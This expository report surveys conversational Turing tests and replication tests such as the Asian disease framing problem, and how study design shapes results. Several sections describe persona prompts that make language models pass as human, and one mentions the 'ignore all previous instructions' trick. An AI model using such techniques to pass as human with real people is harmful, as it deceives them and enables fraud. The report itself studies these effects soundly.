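# Conversational Turing Tests and Replication Tests as Measures of Machine Human-Likeness

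## What it means to test whether a machine is human-like

Human-likeness is the degree to which a machine's behaviour matches that of people in some stated respect, such as how it chats or how it chooses between a safe bet and a gamble. Researchers measure it in two main ways. In a conversational Turing test, a person talks by text or voice with a hidden partner and judges whether that partner is human or machine. In a replication test, researchers repeat a published psychology or economics experiment with a machine in place of the human volunteers and check whether they get the same result. The conversational test goes back to a 1950 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Today's replication tests rely on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Such a program can be given an experiment's instructions and answer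 in ordinary words.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it with a game. He thought that answering the question by the ordinary meaning of its words would amount to taking an opinion poll. The first version of the game involves no machine. An interrogator questions a man and a woman, who are out of sight and known only as X and Y, and tries to work out which is which. Their answers are typewritten so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. In Turing's example, the man is asked about his hair length and replies that his longest strands are about nine inches. The woman can say that she is the real woman, but the man can type the same thing.

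Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. The original test therefore compared the machine's success at passing for a woman with a man's. In the simpler version generally used today, an interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is which. Turing called the hidden players "witnesses", and researchers still use the word.

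Besides hiding voices, typed conversation separated a person's intellectual capacities from the physical ones, so that a machine would not lose because it lacked skin or a face. It also let the interrogator raise almost any subject. Turing's sample exchange includes poetry, arithmetic and chess. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it fits his assumption that a machine's best strategy is to answer as a person naturally would, since instant and faultless arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

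The paper also contains a forecast that readers have often mistaken for a pass mark. Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of around a billion binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator, after five minutes of questioning, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats the percentage and the length of the conversation as adjustable settings, which Turing fixed only for his prediction. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he set neither a duration nor a number of games for the test, and scholars still disagree about scoring. Some adopt the figures in the forecast. Others require the machine to do better than chance at convincing the interrogator that it is the human, and others go back to the comparison with the man and the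 woman.

The disagreement has had practical consequences. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 33 per cent of the judges at a competition, and some people claimed it had passed the Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects that the trial was very small and that another program had already fooled half its judges in 1991. A simpler difficulty is that if interrogators are right 70 per cent of the time, they can still tell the machine from the human much better than chance.

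Turing changed both the format of his test and his estimate of when a machine would pass it. In a 1952 radio discussion, he described a jury that questions one hidden player at a time, and he worried that jurors might answer "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. He also said it would be at least a hundred years before a machine passed the unrestricted test.

### Intelligence, passing as human, and similarity of behaviour

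Turing offered his game as a way to approach the question of thinking, and much of the later argument is about whether it can serve that purpose. On the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's reading, he took success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The philosopher Ned Block argued that it is not sufficient. He imagined a machine that is only an enormous table of stored replies, which could hold up its end of a conversation without thinking. Some theorists answer that no such table could pass in the actual world. It is easier to see that success is not necessary. Turing granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a person does. A machine built never to lie would also fail when asked "Are you a machine?", however clever it was.

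A test might measure a machine's intelligence or its ability to pass as human, which are different things. A machine passes if a judge takes it for a person in a given setting and for a given length of time. A different judge, or ten more minutes, may change the verdict on the same machine.

A machine's behaviour is similar to people's if it responds as they do in the same situation, whether or not it fools anyone. A program could state in every reply that it is a program and still make the choices people make, while another could convince a stranger in a five-minute conversation that it is human and then handle money or risk unlike any known group of people. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, argue that as language models improve, passing a Turing test depends more on imitating style and is less a sign of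 any deeper match with human behaviour. They have a stake in the argument because they built a replication test of their own, but the distinction between passing as human and behaving as people do holds whichever test one prefers.

This report covers whether a machine can pass as human and how similar its behaviour is to that of humans. Neither passing as human nor behaving like one establishes that a machine is intelligent, or bears directly on whether it is conscious.

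### An experiment to replicate: the Asian disease problem

For *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave short classroom questionnaires to students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia. In one problem, students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease, expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programmes for fighting it. One group read descriptions of the outcomes in terms of lives saved, while a second group read about the same outcomes in terms of deaths.

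| | Gain wording (152 people) | Loss wording (155 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 200 people will be saved | 400 people will die |
| Risky option | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 1/3 chance of no deaths, 2/3 chance of 600 deaths |
| Share choosing the sure option | 72% | 22% |
| Share choosing the risky option | 28% | 78% |

The two columns describe identical programmes. With 600 lives at stake, saving 200 is the same as losing 400, and the risky programme also saves 200 on average (a third of 600). A person may reasonably prefer either programme, but a preference that depends on the wording is hard to defend. The majority nevertheless switched from the sure option to the gamble when the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. They explain it by proposing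 that the felt value of an outcome grows more slowly than its size. Saving 600 people does not feel three times as good as saving 200, so the sure gain looks attractive. Similarly, 600 deaths do not feel one and a half times as bad as 400, so the gamble looks better than the sure loss.

This experiment illustrates most of the vocabulary of replication testing. Each wording is a *condition*, a version of the task that differs from the others in a way the experimenter controls. An *effect* is a difference in responses between conditions, here a drop of 50 percentage points in the share choosing the sure option. Each student saw only one wording, so the effect appears only when the groups are compared. A replication test therefore needs many answers from a machine.

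Experimenters also have to say which difference they mean. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, invents a case in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure option under the gain wording and 3 of 30 under the loss wording. The wording shifted choices in the expected direction, but most people gambled under each wording, so preferences did not reverse. Someone who had predicted a reversal would have to call the experiment a failure.

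An *effect size* puts the magnitude of a difference on a standard scale, so that researchers can compare experiments that used different measures. For two proportions a common choice is Cohen's *h*:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

With p₁ = 0.72 and p₂ = 0.22, *h* is 2.03 − 0.98, or about 1.05. The usual measure for averages is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Values of *h* and *d* are roughly comparable. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large, so the 1981 result is very large.

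The *p-value* is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions had no effect. For the original experiment it is below 0.001. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) ran a similar survey on 1,000 Americans in 2020, with the disease changed to COVID-19. The gap between the gain and loss wordings was only about 5 percentage points, and the p-value was 0.23. This means that if wording had no influence, about 23 in every 100 such surveys would still show a gap at least that big. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A low p-value does not mean the effect is large, because even a trivial difference will produce one if the sample is big enough.

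Gaines's survey was a *replication*, a new run of an experiment that recreates its essential conditions with new participants. It failed, though most other replications from the pandemic found a clear effect, as did the largest ones. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Klein, Ratliff and colleagues reran the disease problem along with twelve other effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. They found a framing effect with a *d* of 0.60, and Kühberger cites a later survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries that found an *h* of 0.61. People do shift with the wording, but by little more than half as much as the first experiment suggested. A model with an effect of 0.6 would therefore fall well short of the original result but, as far as anyone can now tell, match people almost exactly.

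### How a language model takes part

To run the disease problem on a language model, a researcher's program sends the model a text called a prompt. The prompt may begin with an instruction to answer as a human participant in a psychology study, sometimes with an age, a gender and an occupation, or with a whole life story. The experiment's instructions follow, with one of the two wordings. The program records which option the model names, then starts the next run with no trace of the previous one. Each run is one simulated participant. Liu and colleagues, who include the disease problem among twelve reconstructed studies, used 6,588 simulated participants for every pairing of a model with a type of role description. Runs differ partly because the descriptions can differ and partly because text generation is random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next word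 or fragment of a word, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw varies. Near zero, the most probable word is nearly always chosen, so a thousand runs would give nearly identical answers. Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because they wanted the answers to vary as a population's would. This variation may not resemble the variation among real people.

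The analysis is then the same as for students in a classroom. Researchers calculate the share choosing the sure option under each wording, and the size and p-value of the difference. This is an odd test of human-likeness, because a perfectly consistent reasoner would give the same answer under both wordings and so fail to replicate the human effect, as many models do. A machine can therefore score as less human-like on this task because it is more rational than people.

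### Why people want the measurement

Much of the demand for such tests comes from researchers who want to use models in place of people. Liu and colleagues list uses such as surrogate participants in social science experiments, simulated populations of users, and simulated organisations and markets. All of these uses depend on the model behaving like the people it replaces. Suppose a health agency tested two wordings of a vaccination leaflet on simulated readers. If real readers responded to framing but the model did not, the agency would conclude that the wording made no difference and might print the worse leaflet. This could happen even if the simulated readers could pass for human in conversation.

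The risk of deception depends on whether a machine can pass as human, not on how it would answer the disease problem. A machine that strangers take for a person can be used for fraud and for spreading false information. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Cameron Jones, a psychologist who studied the question there, concludes that people should be much less confident that a stranger online is human, now that prompted models can pass in conversations of five or fifteen minutes.

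Cognitive scientists have an older interest in such tests. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, nobody can assess progress towards human-level AI without some test. On one reading of Turing, success in his game is also evidence that the machine imitates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. That inference is much disputed, and a verdict of "human" or "machine" is not enough to support it. A scientist who wants to use a model to study the mind has to know which human habits of judgement it shares and where it differs.

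## How a conversational Turing test is run and which choices change the result

Anyone who runs a conversational Turing test has to decide what Turing left open, such as how long the players talk, who asks the questions and what the machine knows about the game. These choices can determine the outcome. Interrogators took a machine for the human in 73 per cent of games in one recent experiment, but only once in 37 games in another.

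### Five minutes with two strangers

The 73 per cent figure comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), a preprint that the two cognitive scientists later expanded and published in the journal PNAS as *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). Their 284 participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who took part for course credit, and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Everyone played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness.

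In each round, the interrogator used a split screen to chat with two witnesses, another participant and a machine, and sent the first message to each. Players sent one message at a time, of up to 300 characters, and neither witness could see the other's chat. The software delayed the machine's replies according to the length of the messages, since instant answers would have revealed which witness was the machine. After five minutes at most, the interrogator chose which witness was human, rated their own confidence and gave a reason. Interrogators did not learn between rounds whether they had been right. Conversations had a median of eight messages in 4.2 minutes.

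Interrogators were randomly assigned one of six machines. Four were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with and without a persona prompt, which is a set of written instructions about what character and style to adopt. The other two were GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, without a persona prompt, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules. The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator judged the machine to be the human, so guessing would give 50 per cent.

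| Machine | Win rate with undergraduates | Win rate with online workers | All 1,023 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% of 107 games | 76% of 147 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% of 108 | 65% of 139 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% of 53 | 47% of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% of 65 | 42% of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% of 60 | 27% of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% of 54 | 25% of 71 | 21% |

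### One hidden partner or two

Jones and Bergen used the three-party format, in which an interrogator questions a human and a machine and decides which is the human. In the two-party format, like that of Turing's 1952 jury, interrogators judge one witness at a time, so the result depends heavily on how ready they are to say "human". An interrogator who always says "machine", as Turing feared jurors might, will fail every machine and every real person too. A two-party result therefore means little unless we know how often the same interrogators accepted real people. The three-party format removes this problem because the interrogator must choose one witness as the human and reject the other. It also lets the interrogator compare the machine with a real person instead of only a mental picture of one.

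The largest two-party test was Human or Not, an online game that Daniel Jannai and colleagues launched in 2023. More than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats with either another player or one of several language models with invented personalities. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players correctly identified their partner in 68 per cent of all games but in only 60 per cent of those against a machine. These figures are hard to interpret because nobody had a fixed role, so both sides asked questions and guessed. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026) points out that a human player could deliberately imitate a chatbot to mislead the other.

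In earlier five-minute, two-party tests by Jones, Bergen and others, interrogators judged GPT-4 with a persona prompt to be human 54 per cent of the time and GPT-4o with a persona prompt 77 per cent. GPT-4o scored 21 per cent in the three-party games in the table, but it had no persona prompt there, so the difference cannot be attributed to the second witness alone.

Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, tested Llama 3.2 1B in two versions of the test to measure the effect of a stricter design. The model is several hundred times smaller than the LLaMa in Jones and Bergen's study. In the simple version, online workers chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the enhanced version, they passed a quiz on the instructions and then compared two partners for five minutes, and a correct verdict earned both the interrogator and the human witness a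 50-cent bonus. When the model had a persona prompt, correct verdicts rose from 18 of 41 (44 per cent) in the simple version to 22 of 31 (71 per cent) in the enhanced one. Without a persona prompt, they rose from 68 to 93 per cent.

These are large gains, but format, length, payment and screening all changed together. Every hidden partner in the simple version was a machine, so the 44 per cent is the rate at which people answered "machine". People who were merely suspicious would have scored well without noticing anything about their partners. The experiment gives some reason to think that stricter tests are harder for machines, but it cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the second witness.

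### Minutes and messages

Critics often object that five-minute tests end before the machine has had time to make a mistake. Jones and Bergen responded with a 15-minute replication, in which 205 new participants from Prolific played 396 games and could not stop early. Conversations reached a median of 22 messages, almost three times as many as before. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. With the same persona prompt, GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its 150 games and LLaMa won 56 per cent of its 151. ELIZA won 17 per cent of its 95.

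In the longer game, LLaMa won 56 per cent, about nine points below the 65 per cent it had won against online workers at five minutes. Its overall five-minute result was also 56 per cent, but that figure includes the undergraduates. ELIZA fell by a similar amount, from 27 to 17 per cent. Both drops are what one would expect if extra time helps interrogators, though samples of this size could produce either by chance. The GPT results cannot show whether extra time helps, because the model changed along with the time limit.

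Temtsin and colleagues ran the test without a time limit. At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, they put an interrogator in one room and a human witness in another, with GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as the machine. Each person played once, after an untimed practice session. Interrogators identified the machine in 36 of 37 games. The researchers suggest that short time limits may explain why machines passed in other studies.

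Their own data give this explanation little support. The length of a game did not predict whether the interrogator was right. Half of the games against the machine ended within 12 minutes, which is less time than interrogators had when they failed to identify GPT-5 and LLaMa. Most of the gap must have other causes, which could include the older model, its instructions, the supervised rooms and participants not hurrying through a series of games for pay.

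A Finnish experiment from May 2026 also had no time limit, and the machine passed. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected it to fail because models learn from far less Finnish than English and everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Each of the 36 participants acted as both judge and human witness in the same session. A judge typed a question, which went to another participant and to ChatGPT 5.2, and both answers appeared at the same time. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. Seventeen verdicts were right and 16 were wrong. The researchers counted the other three as undecided because the judges had marked themselves as uncertain.

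The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. Duration is therefore a poor measure of how hard a test is, since a 15-minute chat may contain more exchanges than an hour-long session. The sample is also small. Excluding undecided verdicts, the judges were correct 17 times out of 33, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 35 to 67 per cent.

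### Who asks the questions

With the same persona instructions, LLaMa won 45 per cent of its games with undergraduates and 65 per cent with online workers. Every other machine also did better with the online workers, though for GPT-4.5 with a persona the difference was only six percentage points. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang or where to eat on campus.

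The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interrogators, however, because the prompts differed slightly between the groups and the human witnesses differed too. To match what real participants would know, the prompt included the course schedule for the undergraduates and the rate of pay for the online workers. Students had to identify a fellow student, while online workers, whose average age was 39, had to identify another online worker. A less convincing human witness can help a machine as much as a less careful interrogator can.

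Neither familiarity with language models nor frequent chatbot use consistently predicted accuracy across the two groups, and neither did so in the 15-minute games. All of these participants were laypeople, so the finding may not apply to specialists. Temtsin and colleagues excluded computer science and philosophy students from the games against the machine because Turing said in 1952 that the jury should not be experts on machines. Rahimov and colleagues instead propose longer tests with interrogators experienced at detecting language models, and would allow both witnesses to use the internet and other AI systems. Jones and Bergen also suggest trying experts, along with practice, feedback and games lasting an hour or more. Neither of these two teams has run the versions it proposes.

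Wellyanto and colleagues used a different kind of expert, people who knew the witness. In their Personal Imitation Game, from November 2026, the interrogator has up to ten minutes to tell a friend from someone imitating that friend. All three players talk in one chat about a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper roof, and the rules forbid personal questions that would reveal the answer. When all the players were human, interrogators correctly identified their friend in 17 of 30 games.

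The researchers then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to build an imitator of the lead author. It could search ten years of his private messages, and its prompt contained his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a short autobiography. In ten games the machine played against one of his friends, who also tried to imitate him, and the interrogator picked the machine seven times. In another 20 games it played against the lead author himself and won seven. Neither result differs reliably from chance, nor does the human baseline. The scores also differ from the usual win rates because the interrogators were trying to recognise a friend rather than detect a machine. The researchers did not tell them that an AI was playing, and when asked afterwards only 6 of the 20 said they had suspected it.

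The interrogator can also be a machine. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one written by a person and one by a model, to more than 3,800 people and to GPT models. They scored the judges on a sensitivity scale where zero means guessing. When GPT-5 wrote the machine answers, people scored 0.8 if asked to find the machine's answer and 0.3 if asked to find the human's. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 on both tasks. The older GPT-4 had done worse than people when judging answers by GPT-4.

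The advantage may not carry over to other settings. Agarwal (2026), in *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human*, reports on a study in which seven chatbots acting as judges caught only three AI participants in 98 tests. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, covers 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges, and conversation was one of six tasks. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) gives AI judges 557 pairs of dialogues from Jones and Bergen's games. Using finished transcripts makes the test easy to repeat, but the judges can't follow up on a suspicious answer.

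### What the machine is told

Both of Jones and Bergen's prompts told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human. Both also described the game and supplied recent news, so that ignorance of recent events would not give the model away. The persona prompt added a character: a young, rather introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. This addition raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent and LLaMa's from 38 to 56 per cent, with improvements for both models in both groups of participants. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA.

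The size of the effect partly reflects how the researchers chose the prompt. They had tried five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and kept the best performers. This is a reasonable way to test whether any current system can pass, but the 73 per cent score is for a carefully selected combination of model and character, and an arbitrary persona might score much lower.

Jones and Bergen argue that a pass still belongs to the machine when people wrote its persona prompt, since every program needs instructions of some kind and developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They accept that the models' weak performance without a persona is informative. In the UC San Diego announcement, Bergen's explanation is that the models can appear human but are less able to work out what that requires.

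The Finnish test casts doubt on whether that still holds. Segersven and Henttonen described their experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. Its prompt calls for an ordinary Finn aged 18 to 35 who types quickly, forgets details, sometimes dodges a question, and avoids lists and constant friendly agreement. The American researchers had found a very similar prompt by trial and error. But Segersven and Henttonen added an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one clue the judges might have used.

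Instructions may also have hurt GPT-4-Turbo's performance in New Zealand. Temtsin and colleagues told it to play a student at the university, use formal language, make frequent grammatical mistakes, answer in no more than two sentences, and rarely ask questions in return. A stiff, error-prone student is a less natural character than a shy teenager who writes slang. Because they tested only one prompt, their result can't separate the effect of the model's limits from the effect of the character it was told to play.

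Rahimov and colleagues varied the prompt and kept the rest of the design fixed. Telling their small model to act like a person with quirks, typos and changes of mind cut the share of correct verdicts by 24 percentage points in the simple version and 22 in the enhanced one. The persona effect therefore appears in two laboratories, with three models and several formats.

### ELIZA as a check on the interrogators

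A win rate of 50 per cent may mean that the machine is very convincing or that the interrogators are not trying. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to distinguish between these explanations, since attentive people ought to recognise a simple program from the 1960s as a machine. Interrogators recognised it in 77 per cent of the five-minute games and 83 per cent of the 15-minute ones.

Rahimov and colleagues regard the 77 per cent as evidence of a poor test, because almost a quarter of the verdicts favoured a very crude program. Suppose some interrogators guessed at random and all the others spotted ELIZA every time. The guessers would choose ELIZA in half of their games, so its win rate of 23 per cent would mean that 46 per cent of verdicts were guesses. This is an upper limit, and the true share is probably lower, because some interrogators chose ELIZA for a reason, such as finding it too rude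 to be an AI. Guessing pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent, so it could have inflated LLaMa's 45 per cent with undergraduates, but it cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent.

The Finnish test had no such control, so its near-even split could come from a convincing model, judges who had no useful strategy, or both. Temtsin and colleagues had less need for a control because their interrogators, who were right 36 times out of 37, were clearly paying attention.

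### What counts as passing

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. This rule makes small experiments easier to pass. Under the usual 5 per cent threshold, a machine could win 13 of 36 games, or 36 per cent, and still pass, because 36 games are too few for that result to rule out a true win rate of 50 per cent. Over 1,000 games it would need to win a little more than 47 per cent. The same machine can also pass with one group of participants and fail with another. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42 per cent of its games with online workers, which was not significantly below half, but it clearly failed with the undergraduates at 28 per cent.

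A stricter rule requires the machine to win significantly more than half of its games. GPT-4.5 with a persona met it in both groups, while LLaMa met it only with the online workers. GPT-5's 59 per cent in the 15-minute games was borderline. Rahimov and colleagues object that a perfect imitation should tie with people, so a score above 50 per cent is a sign of a faulty experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that some people come across as more human than others, and that a machine may too.

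Temtsin and colleagues, unusually, applied Turing's own comparison with a man pretending to be a woman. Interrogators identified the players correctly in 16 of 37 such games, or 43 per cent, which is not reliably different from chance. The comparison therefore set almost the same standard as the 50 per cent rule, and GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of both. The lowest standard in use is the 30 per cent from Turing's forecast, which even GPT-4.5 without a persona would meet.

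### The choices that matter most

The table restates the results as the share of correct verdicts, which for three-party games is 100 per cent minus the win rate.

| Test | Format and time | Machine | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Not | Two-party, 2 minutes | Several models with personas | 60% of games against a machine |
| Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced version | Three-party, 5 minutes | Llama 3.2 1B, persona | 71% of 31 |
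| Jones and Bergen | Three-party, up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5, persona | 27% of 254 |
| Jones and Bergen, replication | Three-party, 15 minutes | GPT-5, persona | 41% of 150 |
| Temtsin and colleagues | Three-party, no limit | GPT-4-Turbo, student role | 97% of 37 |
| Segersven and Henttonen | Three-party, no limit, in Finnish | ChatGPT 5.2, self-written persona | 47% of 36, with 8% undecided |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Three-party, up to 10 minutes, among friends | Gemini 1.5 Pro imitating one man | 65% of 20 |

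Among the choices varied within a single study, the persona prompt changes the result most. It raised GPT-4.5's win rate by 37 points and LLaMa's by 18. The choice of participants comes next, with differences of 6 to 21 points between undergraduates and online workers. However, the interrogators and the human witnesses changed together in that comparison, so their effects can't be separated. Tripling the time lowered LLaMa's win rate by about nine points, which may be chance. No comparison has isolated the effect of adding a second witness, because each one also changed something else. Changing the pass mark doesn't affect the win rate, but it can change whether a model passes.

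None of these measured effects is large enough to explain the difference between Temtsin and colleagues' 97 per cent and Jones and Bergen's 27 per cent. Explaining it would take an experiment that neither group has reported, using the same model and persona prompt in both the supervised rooms and the online game. The experiment would also need a current model. The newest model in the table, ChatGPT 5.2, was already in use in May 2026, so these scores cannot show how well models released in the second half of that year would do.

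## What a judge's verdict does and does not show

When a machine wins a game, an interrogator has taken it for a person. This shows that the machine behaves like a person only if the interrogator looked at the behaviour in question and would have noticed a difference, and both assumptions are open to doubt.

### Style and expectation

Most interrogators chat, although Turing expected them to ask about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen classified interrogators' strategies in their five-minute games, and a single game could fall into several categories. Interrogators made small talk, for instance about the witness's job or day, in 61 per cent of games. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50 per cent, asked outright whether the witness was human in 19 per cent, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

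The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts followed the same pattern. Linguistic style, such as a typo or a "humanly" turn of phrase, made up 27 per cent of the reasons, and the flow of the conversation another 23 per cent. Some interrogators wrote only that they could "just tell". Verdicts were most accurate when interrogators took less popular approaches, either typing nonsense or telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions, a well-known trick for making a language model drop its role. They were least accurate when interrogators asked about the weather or about experiences such as being in love, perhaps because models have learned from so much human writing on these subjects. Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the odd messages exposed the machines or whether more skilful interrogators happened to send them.

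Many verdicts therefore depend on the interrogator's idea of how people and chatbots write, which can be badly wrong. *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025) reproduces two verdicts that interrogators gave with complete confidence. One interrogator decided that a real person was an AI, reasoning that the replies seemed robotic and that nobody would bring chips and guacamole to a Friendsgiving dinner. Another decided that GPT-4o was human because it wrote "hbu" and "prob".

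An older worry is the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit simple programs with human qualities. As Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), ELIZA looks for keywords and returns a stock reply. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may reply with a question about what else comes to mind when they think of their father. Even so, the secretary of ELIZA's inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately.

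ELIZA seems to have won in Jones and Bergen's games more because interrogators didn't recognize it as a chatbot than because they saw a mind in it. Some chose it because they found it sarcastic or rude.

Jones and Bergen accept much of this criticism. In their view, the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human, or how badly it fits their idea of an AI. This would explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people. Interrogators picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were responding to some difference between the two witnesses and drawing the wrong conclusion from it. The win rate is therefore not evidence that the witnesses were indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. Because expectations change, the same machine could score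 differently in a few years.

### Careless judges and near-ties

Inattentive interrogators can produce a near-tie too. Suppose a machine wins 45 per cent of its games. One possible explanation is that 87.5 per cent of the interrogators guess, while the other 12.5 per cent pay attention and are right 90 per cent of the time. The machine then wins half of the guessers' games and a tenth of the rest:

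0.875 × 0.50 + 0.125 × 0.10 = 0.4375 + 0.0125 = 0.45

Another possibility is that every interrogator pays attention but is right only 55 per cent of the time, which also gives the machine a 45 per cent win rate. The machine would then be a very good imitation, whereas under the first explanation it is easy to spot but hardly any interrogators are paying attention.

The null-result problem is that researchers treat a failure to find a difference as evidence that there is none. Judges may fail to find a difference because they are guessing, but the ELIZA control rules out this explanation for Jones and Bergen's undergraduates. If 87.5 per cent of them had been guessing, ELIZA would have won at least 43.75 per cent of its games with them, but it won only 18 per cent.

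Up to 37 per cent of the undergraduates' verdicts on ELIZA could have been guesses. If they guessed as often about LLaMa with a persona, its 45 per cent win rate would combine 50 per cent on guessed verdicts with about 43 per cent on the rest. Guessing would then have raised LLaMa's score by less than three points, so carelessness is a poor explanation for its near-tie.

An easy control can mislead, because judges who pass it may still miss a subtle difference. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, in the neuroscientist Gabriel Kreiman's group at Harvard Medical School, showed judges the path of a gaze across an image and asked whether it came from a person or a model. *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, a 2025 version of their study, reports that when the gaze stayed fixed on one random point, judges recognised it as artificial 82 per cent of the time. But when the researchers laid identical gaze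 patterns over different images, judges were right only half the time. They were paying attention, but they apparently didn't know how human eye movements relate to a picture.

Jones and Bergen used GPT-4o without a persona as a more demanding control than ELIZA, and interrogators usually recognised it as a machine. They could therefore detect a fairly modern language model when it wrote in roughly its usual voice. This doesn't show that they would detect a machine that wrote like a person but reasoned or handled risk differently, and few of them asked questions that could have revealed such a difference.

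### Differences that people miss

The 72,191 tests by Kreiman's group also bear on whether answers that people cannot tell apart are alike. The answers came from 636 people and 37 AI models. In the main tests, a judge saw one answer or conversation at a time and said whether it came from a person or a machine. The table gives the results for human judges, and 50 per cent in the last column means they could not tell people from machines at all.

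| Task | Human answers recognised | Machine answers recognised | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing image captions | 67% | 46% | 57% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 53% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 57% |
| Naming an image's main colour | 55% | 61% | 58% |
| Naming objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 58% |
| Eye movements | 63% | 50% | 57% |

Human judges did only slightly better than chance on every task. For the language tasks, Zhang and colleagues also trained AI judges, which were simple classifiers that convert a text into a list of numbers and learn a boundary between human and machine examples. The caption classifier recognised 72 per cent of human captions and 83 per cent of machine captions, although it never saw the images. A classifier also easily beat people at word association. The conversation classifier recognised 65 per cent of human sentences and 67 per cent of machine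 sentences, even though it judged one sentence at a time while people read whole exchanges.

So the machines' answers differed systematically from people's, and human judges missed much of the difference. But the classifiers had the advantage of training on many labelled examples. When the researchers gave them only as many as human judges had received in a short training session, people did better on captions, classifiers did better on word association, and the two were about equal on conversation. Classifiers also did slightly worse than people on conversation when tested on a model missing from their training data. Much of their success on conversation may therefore come from having trained on the same models they were tested on.

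Not every difference that a classifier can detect matters. A model might choose slightly unusual words and still describe a picture much as a person would. A description can also be good without sounding human. For example, the caption-writing model GIT scored higher than another, BLIP, on a standard measure of caption quality, but human judges more often took BLIP's captions for a person's.

Language models can also serve as judges without special training. In 1996 Watt proposed an inverted Turing test, which *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) describes and adapts. The machine acts as the judge and passes if it sorts witnesses as people do, recognising the machines that people recognise and being fooled by those that fool people. A machine with perfect accuracy would fail. GPT-5 would probably fail too, because it beat people at spotting machine-written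 answers in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

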